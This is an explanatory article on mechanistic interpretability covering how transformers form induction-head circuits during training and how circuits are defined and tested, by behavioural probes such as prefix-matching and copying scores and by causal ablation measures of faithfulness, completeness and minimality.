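# How training builds circuits in sequence models, and how a circuit is defined by what it does

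## The parts of a transformer and how training changes them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. Its weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the predictions. Researchers have found circuits inside trained models, which are sets of components that carry out an identifiable computation through their connections. The best understood is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it.

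A model's weights start random, and training adjusts them using only a measure of how good the model's predictions are. This raises the questions of how the weights come to contain a working mechanism, and what justifies the claim that they contain that mechanism rather than another with the same outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the source of both questions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Answering either question requires knowing something about what training minimises and the parts that the weights make up.

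### From random weights to trained ones

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model outputs one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the text. Because the text already contains that token, every position is a training example.

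The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Over $N$ predictions, with $\theta$ standing for all the weights together,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

A model that assigns equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 per token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it gives it a probability of one.

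The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. For a single prediction, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that token's probability. For any other token, the derivative is that token's probability. If the correct token has probability 0.1, its derivative is −0.9, so training pushes its logit up strongly. As $p$ nears 1, the derivative approaches 0 and the push weakens. The chain rule is used to compute every weight's entry from these output derivatives. It multiplies factors along each path through the network, so the entry for one weight depends on the current values of the others on its path.

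One step of gradient descent moves all the weights at once against the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses the loss on a small sample of the data, called a batch, and most training runs use a variant of the rule that rescales the step for each weight. The loss contains no term for circuits. Structure develops in the weights because, over many steps, slightly more of it led to slightly better predictions on the current batch, or because it developed alongside something else that improved them.

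To follow this process, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A useful schedule puts most of them early. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models on a billion tokens each and kept 30 checkpoints per model: two within the first half-million tokens, then one per million up to ten million, and the rest at widening intervals. Public models often lack such closely spaced early checkpoints. The first OLMo checkpoint, they note, comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time the induction circuit has probably formed.

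Running the trained model on an input is called inference, and the weights stay fixed during it. The model can still use information from earlier in the input to improve its predictions, which is called in-context learning. For instance, it may predict a surname better once the surname has occurred. Since the weights don't change, this information must be carried by the intermediate values the network computes before its output.

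### The residual stream and the attention head

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) provides the description of their parts that circuit research relies on. It rewrites the transformer's equations in a form that is mathematically equivalent to the usual one and slower to run, but much easier to analyze.

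A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Together these vectors are called the residual stream. Each one begins as the embedding of the token at its position, a learned vector that stands for that token. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits. Because layers pass information only by adding to the residual stream, a later layer can use what a much earlier one added, provided that it reads from the same directions (the same subspace) of the vector and no layer in between has cancelled the information.

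A transformer with no layers would go straight from embedding to unembedding. It could predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it could do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. The same direct path exists in every larger transformer, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often handles pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Each layer has several, working side by side. (Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately; the induction circuit can do without them.) If $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, the output of one head at position $i$ is

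$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right).$$

Training sets the weights in the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which form two pairs. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each position up to and including the current one into a key. The product of a query and a key is a score (implementations also divide it by a constant), and softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large attention weight. This query-key part determines where the head reads. The other pair forms the output-value part, $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head writes into the stream at position $i$ when it reads from position $j$.

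Elhage and colleagues call these the "QK circuit" and the "OV circuit", though each is only a part of one head. The two are separable in a strict sense. Take a model made only of attention heads, and ignore a normalisation step. If we run it once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. All the non-linearity therefore comes from computing the attention weights, which determine where each head reads.

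Separating the query-key and output-value parts of a head causes errors. In a transformer with one attention layer, a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The query-key part links "in" and "at" to the earlier "keep", and the output-value part links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". But no part of the head handles all three words jointly, so the same head must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their models. They describe a one-layer model as a table of word-pair statistics plus a collection of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more likely. Most heads in these models copy tokens from the context, but only to places where general statistics make the copied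 token plausible.

### Wiring the induction circuit

A model with two layers can do something more general. If the text "A B C A", preceded by a special start marker, repeats itself, the next token should be B, whatever tokens the letters stand for. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads in successive layers predict B.

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head, which attends from every position to the one just before it. Its output-value part copies the previous token's identity into a separate subspace of the residual stream, so it does not overwrite the current token. After the first layer, the vector at B's position encodes both B and the A that came before it. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) writes this result as the pair $[x_{s-1}, x_s]$, previous token and current token, and proves that two layers with one head each and no feed-forward parts are enough for the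 task.

The second-layer head is the induction head. At the final A, its query-key part forms a query from the current token, and the keys come from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Match with the query from the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | preceded by the start marker | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
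| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

Only position 2 matches, so the induction head attends there. Its output-value part reads the identity of the token at that position, B, and raises the logit of B. If the current token has not occurred before, no position matches, so the head attends to the start marker and has almost no effect.

In symbols, let $e(A)$ and $e(B)$ be the embeddings and $P$ the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. The vector at position 2 is $e(B) + P\,e(A)$, and its score against the final A includes the term

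$$e(A)^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, P\, e(A).$$

This term is large for every token A if $W_Q^{\top} W_K P$ acts as a matching matrix, giving a high score when the same token is on both sides. Three matrices from two different layers must work together to do this. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another.

The account makes two predictions that can be checked in the weights. The query-key path through the previous-token head should match equal tokens, and the output-value part of the induction head should copy. Elhage and colleagues ran a rough test of both by computing the eigenvalues of the two matrices. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The results were strongly positive on both tests for every induction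 head in their two-layer model. They concede that the test is imperfect, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens.

The two-head circuit is the minimal version. A software bug had distorted the original diagram of connections between heads, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Models that store position in the residual stream can use a second algorithm, which works with positions instead of shifted tokens. The wiring above is therefore one way to build induction, and it is well supported in a small model without feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues report the same basic connection to a previous-token head in large models, where it is much harder to work out the whole computation from the weights.

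### Why one ordinary layer does not suffice

In a single layer, the keys come directly from the embeddings, so the key at position 2 of "A B C A" can reflect that the token is B and that it is second, but not that A came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that B and the second A initially share no information. If a head attended to the matching first A instead, it would copy the wrong token, because the vector there contains no information about B, which comes later.

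Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that solves the induction heads task. The task is to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves it for sequences of length $n$, the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

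In the proof, Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants the bit at one position of his choosing. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. Together they build a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a slot of Bob's. Bob puts a question mark in the slot before the bit he wants and zeros in his other slots, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task outputs the wanted bit at the end. In a one-layer model, however, each head passes only a weighted average to the last position. Alice can send her whole contribution to that average in $mp$ bits, or $hmp$ for all the heads, up to a constant factor. So $hmp$ can't be much smaller than $k$, because Alice would then be sending fewer bits than the minimum. The argument doesn't apply to two layers, because the model can combine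 each bit with the preceding slot before any averaging takes place. A constant number of heads and dimensions is then enough, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

Size is therefore the first known exception. Later papers, including *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), describe it as a hidden dimension exponentially larger than the two-layer model's. "Exponentially" here compares linear growth with logarithmic growth, and the theorem describes the growth of the product of heads, dimensions and bits, not width alone. The bound hardly constrains models of ordinary size. A single layer with 8 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a product of about 98,000, far above a context of 1,024 tokens. A better explanation of why ordinary one-layer models lack the circuit is that they don't link B to the A before it.

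The other exception is to alter attention so that this link comes for free. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, replaced each key by a learned mixture of itself and the key one position back:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets for each head. The key at B now carries a trace of A without any help from an earlier layer, and one-layer models with this change do acquire the in-context learning that ordinary ones lack. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, mixed the values in the same way and proved that one such layer can represent an idealised induction head exactly, on the assumption of unlimited numerical precision.

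The effect of the shift depends on whether it is applied to the keys or the queries. *Phase Space Attention* (Maitra, Sood and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on very small models in which a single layer reached an accuracy of 0.949 on an induction task when only the keys were shifted, but stayed below chance when only the queries were. This is consistent with the circuit, in which the position that the head reads from has to carry the information "preceded by A". The evidence comes from a preprint by the chip maker Qualcomm about its own design. On a variant of the task with randomised offsets, the model did best with no shift at all.

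## Defining a circuit by what it does at inference

Researchers know the wiring of the induction circuit in detail only in small models. In models with billions of weights, papers usually identify induction heads by running the model on a test sequence and measuring where its heads attend and what they output. The word "circuit" is used for both the wiring and the measured behavior, but a claim about one may not hold for the other.

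### Weights, subgraphs and functions

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. A feature is a direction in the activations of a layer, and often a single neuron. One of the paper's examples, from the image-recognition network InceptionV1, is a neuron that detects curves at one orientation. It takes input from a cruder curve detector in an earlier layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The strong positive weights lie along a curve of the same shape, so the later neuron responds most when the earlier one fires at many points along such a curve. The algorithm can therefore be read from the weights without running the network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested this reading by building curve detectors from scratch on the same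 principles. They responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a model's computational graph. Its nodes are features or components such as attention heads, and its edges represent information passing between them during a fixed computation. The curve circuit is also a graph, but its edges are learned weights, which are the same for every input. In a transformer, the attention weights change with the input, so the connection between two heads may matter on one text but not on another. Many researchers therefore look for a subgraph for a particular task. They collect inputs that exercise some capability and consider the search successful if the subgraph recovers the model's performance on those inputs.

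A function at inference is what some components accomplish when the model runs. "On seeing A again after A B, attend to B and raise its probability" describes a function without specifying which weights or connections produce it. In the Alignment Forum post *some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien calls a head with this behaviour a behavioural induction head and reserves "mechanistic induction head" for the two-head wiring. Every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioural one, but a behavioural one may lack that wiring. Variengien reports meeting many people who wrongly believe that researchers have worked out the mechanism in large language models.

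### What counts as an induction head

The behavioural definition comes from Olsson and colleagues, who concede that their group's earlier work had been vague about what exactly an induction head was. They wanted a test that would also work on models with up to 13 billion parameters, so they defined an induction head by two properties that it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
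- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Read literally, the published definition of prefix matching describes attention to the token before the earlier occurrence. The accompanying explanation, "the token which induction would suggest comes next", shows that the token after it is meant. A head can qualify however its weights produce this behavior, with or without a previous-token head.

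The tokens are random because in ordinary text a model can make the same prediction in other ways, such as by memorising pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". Olsson and colleagues were worried about a less obvious possibility, a head that copies any earlier token that could plausibly come next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head might raise the probability of "sat" because verbs often follow nouns, whether or not "sat" had followed "cat" before. In a random sequence, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the only useful evidence is the order of the tokens in the first copy. The sampling also leaves out the most common and least common tokens.

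### Measuring a head and measuring the model

Suppose a sequence of $n$ random tokens appears twice, so that positions $n+1$ to $2n$ repeat positions 1 to $n$. If $A_{i,j}$ is a head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$, its prefix-matching score is

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

The earlier copy of the token at position $i$ is at $i-n$, so the token that followed it is at $i-n+1$. For the sequence "A B C A B C", $n$ is 3, and a head might attend as follows:

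| Current position | Correct position to attend to | Attention paid to it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (A) | 2 (B) | 0.8 |
| 5 (B) | 3 (C) | 0.6 |
| 6 (C) | 4 (A) | 0.7 |

The score is $(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.7$. A head with attention of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 would get the same score, so the average doesn't show how reliable the head is from one token to the next.

The test varies between papers. Aoyama and colleagues repeat a sequence of 50 tokens once, or a shorter one if the model's context can't hold 100 tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses 50 tokens and averages over four random seeds. Olsson and colleagues use four consecutive copies of 25 tokens, after a start marker, and average over ten samples. From the third copy on, a head has more than one correct position to attend to, so scores from the two designs aren't strictly comparable.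 In the 50-token version, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014.

The prefix-matching score concerns only where a head reads. Logit attribution measures what its output does to the prediction. Multiplying the head's output at position $i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives its direct contribution to every token's logit, $c_i = W_U\,h(x)_i$. The next steps are to subtract the mean contribution $\bar c_i$, set negative values to zero, and take the target token's share of the total:

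$$\mathrm{LA}_i = \frac{\max(0,\; c_{i,t} - \bar c_i)}{\sum_{v}\max(0,\; c_{i,v} - \bar c_i)}.$$

Here $t$ is the target and $v$ runs over the distinct tokens in the test sequence. If a head's contributions at the second A, after subtracting the mean, are 3 for B, 1 for C and −1 for A, the result is 3/4. In Olsson and colleagues' version, the copying score, the target is whatever token the head attends to. They rescale the score to run from −1, where the head raises only other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the attended one. Both versions count only the direct path from the head to the logits, so they miss any effect that passes through later layers, as Aoyama and colleagues point out.

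Associative recall measures how well the whole model predicts the second copy. If $\hat x_i$ is the model's top prediction for position $i$ given the tokens before it, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\mathbf{1}\{\hat x_i = x_i\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. An alternative is to average the rank of the correct token among the model's predictions. In "A B C A B C", induction supplies the last B and C but not the second A, because nothing has yet followed C. Flawless induction therefore gives an accuracy of 2/3 here and 49/50 with 50 tokens, leaving aside lucky guesses.

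The prefix-matching score and logit attribution are measured for a single head, while associative recall is measured for the whole model. These measures can change at slightly different times during training. Aoyama and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 in which recall accuracy rose a little later than the other measures. They note that a model can raise the correct token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 without any gain in accuracy.

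### From a test score to a claim about text

Researchers often label a head by its score and then use the label to explain what the model does with ordinary text. That inference needs three premises:

1. The probe isolates induction, so nothing else would produce a high score.
2. A high score shows that the head performs the function.
3. What the head does on the probe carries over to natural text.

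The definition itself needs only the first two. Olsson and colleagues treat any wider role for these heads as something to establish separately.

Random tokens rule out memorised associations, but a head can still score well without comparing tokens. If 50 tokens are repeated once, a head that always attends 49 positions back gets a perfect score. Researchers can rule this out by varying the length of the sequence. It is harder to tell how long a prefix the head matches. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two induction heads in GPT-2 small using sparse autoencoders, which break a component's output into many features that are easier to interpret. One head specialised in prefixes of two or more tokens, completing "A B C … A B" with C, while the other mainly matched short prefixes. Both can score well on a repeated random sequence, because long and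 short prefixes almost always identify the same position. The test therefore narrows a head's function to a small family of functions, which is precise enough for most purposes.

#### Attending without copying

A head can attend to the right position and still not copy. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with good prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads don't meet their definition of induction heads, and they didn't explain what the heads do. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that may be doing the same thing. They lower the logit of a token if earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared in the context. On a repeated sequence, once the induction heads have predicted B, such a head would attend to the earlier B and lower its logit. It would therefore have a high prefix-matching score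 but the opposite effect of an induction head.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, usually with a probe that covers the whole head. When the researchers replaced that probe with one for prefix matching alone, which ignores copying, the method became worse at identifying training examples that promote induction.

Prefix matching and copying tend to occur together. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and Aoyama and colleagues report mainly the prefix-matching score because it correlated strongly with logit attribution in their models. Using that score alone is reasonable for tracking a population of heads, but copying is also worth measuring when making a claim about one head in a large model.

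The copying score can also understate what a head contributes. One head that Olsson and colleagues studied helps to translate between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20. They guess that later layers need to process the head's output further before it affects the prediction. The copying score would miss this effect because it measures only the direct path.

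#### Other work on ordinary text

The premise about natural text is the weakest. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", where the answer is "Ann". Two of the heads involved show both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. In this sentence they attend from the second "Tom" to the word after the first one, as expected of induction heads. Copying that word would favour "went", which doesn't help here. Later heads mostly use the information about position in these heads' output. When the researchers replaced that output with the output from a sentence that had a different repeated name in the same positions, the model's preference for the right answer barely changed.

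Variengien adds that two of the heads that move the answer to the end of the sentence also rank in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying. So heads with the same behavioural label play quite different roles in a single sentence. Variengien attributes this to the random sequences, which remove the correlations that heads normally use and leave them only induction to do. If so, the probe detects a fallback behaviour, and a head may usually do something else. The probe may also miss important heads. Variengien mentions some in GPT-2 small that score low on the induction test even though their contribution depends heavily on distant context. Nobody had established whether these heads perform some form of induction on natural text.

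Even in very small models, literal induction is only part of what induction heads do. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns. He compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head entirely. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect on loss. For the induction head, attention to exact one-token matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained by these patterns.

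Other evidence supports carry-over. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the output of every induction head in three models from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and tested them on synthetic sequences that the models had to learn from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that heads with the induction label matter for learning structured sequences, though synthetic sequences differ from ordinary prose.

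#### Similar tokens instead of identical ones

Natural text often repeats a pattern without repeating the words. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, on a broad sample of text. Their induction score is computed like the prefix-matching score, but on literal repetitions in ordinary text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched words across languages, and others matched antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Testing on real text instead of random strings does not capture these looser matches, because the score still counts only matches between identical tokens.

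One of these heads matches rhymes. When "gleam" ends a line of verse, the head attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score into interactions between features. The main query-side feature was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature was a line break after an "ee" sound. The output-value part copied as in any induction head, reading a line break and promoting a line break. This head therefore differs from a literal induction head only in how it selects where to attend. The wiring described for small models can produce this behavior if the matching compares sounds or meanings instead of token identities.

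Translation is also a problem for heads that copy one token at a time, because a word may have more tokens in one language than in another. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives the example of "potatoes", which is two tokens in English but four in French, so the tokens can't be matched one to one. The researchers looked for heads that copy whole words by inserting each head's output into a new context and checking which tokens became more likely. If a head raised the probability of both the next copied token and the one after it, they inferred that it carries a representation of the entire word.

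A head can score high on the literal probe and still do fuzzy matching, because a head that matches similar tokens will also match identical ones. Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying, and that also handled invented categories. They used lines such as "March snake: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. A low score is less informative, because a head that matches only by meaning would fail on random tokens, where there is no meaning to match.

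### Comparison, wiring and cutoffs

The behavioural definition is useful mainly because researchers can apply it to any transformer without analysing its weights. Olsson and colleagues used the same tests on 34 models, from single-layer ones to a 40-layer one, and on up to 200 checkpoints of each small model. Tom Lieberum applied their criterion to the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidate heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. The definition also lets researchers follow induction through training even if different heads perform it at different times. In small attention-only models, researchers can check the behavioural scores against the weights. The copying score correlates with the share of positive eigenvalues in a head's output-value matrix, and the prefix-matching score correlates with a weight-based measure of matching through previous-token heads. No comparable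 check was available for the large models, where researchers most need the behavioural definition.

A score is weak evidence of how a circuit is wired, because no behavioural test can distinguish two algorithms that agree on every input in the test. For example, Olsson and colleagues report evidence of the position-based algorithm in GPT-2. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and writes their position into the current token's vector. The induction head then shifts that position by one and attends there. This circuit could score as well as one built on a previous-token head.

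The definition also doesn't set the score a head needs to count as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum with a clear group of heads far above chance, and the separation is sharper in their small models than in the large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The top 2% of heads on each score hardly overlapped, and the paper treats the two groups as distinct mechanisms. But in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, so many of them would also count as induction heads at the top-10% cutoff that Variengien cites for GPT-2 small.

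A high score doesn't establish that the model's predictions depend on the head. Attention to the right token shows that the head had access to the relevant information, and logit attribution shows that its output directly raised the correct token's logit. But other heads may make the same contribution, or later layers may cancel it. Testing for dependence requires ablating the head and checking the faithfulness of the whole circuit.

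## Testing whether a circuit causes the behaviour

Under a causal definition, a circuit is a set of components that is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour on a stated set of inputs. It is sufficient if the model still shows the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is switched off, and necessary if switching off the circuit weakens or destroys the behaviour.

Researchers measure the behaviour by pairing inputs with a score. For "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Ann" minus the logit of "Tom". For induction, the score can be the log probability of the token that followed the current token last time.

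### Switching a component off

Later layers always receive a vector from an attention head, so ablating the head means replacing that vector with another. The three common replacements are a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over a set of reference inputs (mean ablation), and the head's output on one other input (resample ablation).

Suppose one number in a head's output is 11 when the right answer is the first name in the sentence and 9 when it is the second. Zero ablation replaces this number with 0, which removes both the difference between the two cases and the constant value of about 10 that the head supplies in either case. Later layers may rely on that constant, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to choosing a name. Mean ablation inserts 10, which keeps the constant but removes the information about which name is right. Resample ablation might insert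 a 9 where the head would have produced an 11. Later layers normally receive values like 9, but here it corresponds to the wrong name.

*Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, reports that zero ablation gave noisy results. The researchers instead used mean ablation, averaging over reference sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Kate gave the bag to". An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because all of them repeat one. The researchers averaged separately within each template so that the inserted vectors kept the grammatical information for each position.

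Activation patching applies resample ablation to one component at a time:

1. Run the model on a clean input and record the score.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, which differs in the detail that decides the answer, and save every component's output.
3. Run the clean input again, but replace one component's output with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the new score with the first.

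A large drop means the component carried information the model used. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting clean outputs into a corrupted run to see whether they restore the answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that the two directions test different things when applied to a whole circuit. If researchers insert clean outputs into the circuit during a corrupted run, the clean signal can still spread through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit during a clean run forces the signal through the circuit.

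Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so it doesn't separate the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. Path patching replaces the head's output only where chosen later components read it. In GPT-2 small, the researchers started from the logits and worked backwards. They first found the Name Movers, heads that copy the name that appears only once to the output. They then found four heads that steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and after those, the heads that detect the repetition.

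### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads and defined three criteria for testing it. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated.

A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The full model had a logit difference of 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position, because each head stays active only at the positions where the circuit uses it. The researchers left every feed-forward layer intact. Ablating all the feed-forward layers after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the 26 heads suffice only with those layers in place.

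A percentage of the full model's score gives the circuit credit for whatever the model achieves with every component ablated. Many later papers subtract that baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use

$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit alone has 3.2, and the fully ablated model has 0.4, then

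$$f = \frac{3.2 - 0.4}{4.0 - 0.4} = \frac{2.8}{3.6} \approx 0.78.$$

Without the baseline, the result would be 0.80. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, but scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A circuit can outperform the model if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. The score of 3.48 is a poor result because the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

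#### Two heads that can each do the job

Faithfulness can't show whether a circuit is complete. If two heads both send the correct name forward, and one copy is enough for the later layers, a circuit that includes only one of the heads can be faithful but incomplete.

| Ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| nothing | 4.0 |
| head 1 | 4.0 |
| head 2 | 4.0 |
| both heads | 0.4 |

Ablating either head alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the name. A search that keeps only components with an individual effect would therefore discard both, although the model can't do the task without at least one of them. A circuit that contains only head 1 has a perfect faithfulness score of 1, but it leaves out half of what the model uses.

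Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same components. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the circuit is head 1 alone and $K$ is also head 1, nothing is left of the circuit and its score falls to 0.4. The model still has head 2 and stays at 4.0. The incompleteness score is 3.6, which exposes the missing head.

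Minimality requires every component $v$ to matter in some setting. There must be a set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the circuit with both heads, removing head 1 has no effect at first. Once head 2 is gone, removing head 1 lowers the score from 4.0 to 0.4. Each head therefore earns its place.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When the researchers ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as Backup Name Movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like Name Movers, while the other four did something different.

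The completeness results were mixed. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a greedy search that added one component at a time found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that the model uses when those subsets are removed. In the minimality test, each component changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting, which is a low bar. A simpler circuit without the backup heads would have looked better on faithfulness alone, with a gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it was clearly less complete on random subsets.

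Ablating one component at a time can also make a part look necessary when it isn't. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the right output is $x_2$. One component outputs $x_2$ and two others both output $x_1$. The circuit combines the three with exclusive-or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. Hadad et al. distinguish four grades of minimality. The weakest requires at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit, and the next requires this of every component. The third requires that removing any group of components breaks the circuit, and the strongest requires that no smaller faithful circuit exists. The three-part circuit reaches only the second grade, because the two copies of $x_1$ can be removed together.

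#### A prediction from the circuit

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence, as in "Tom and Ann went to the shop. Ann had a good day. Tom gave the bag to". GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so added length doesn't explain the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit, but the result is still useful evidence because it comes from changing the input and doesn't depend on any choice of ablation.

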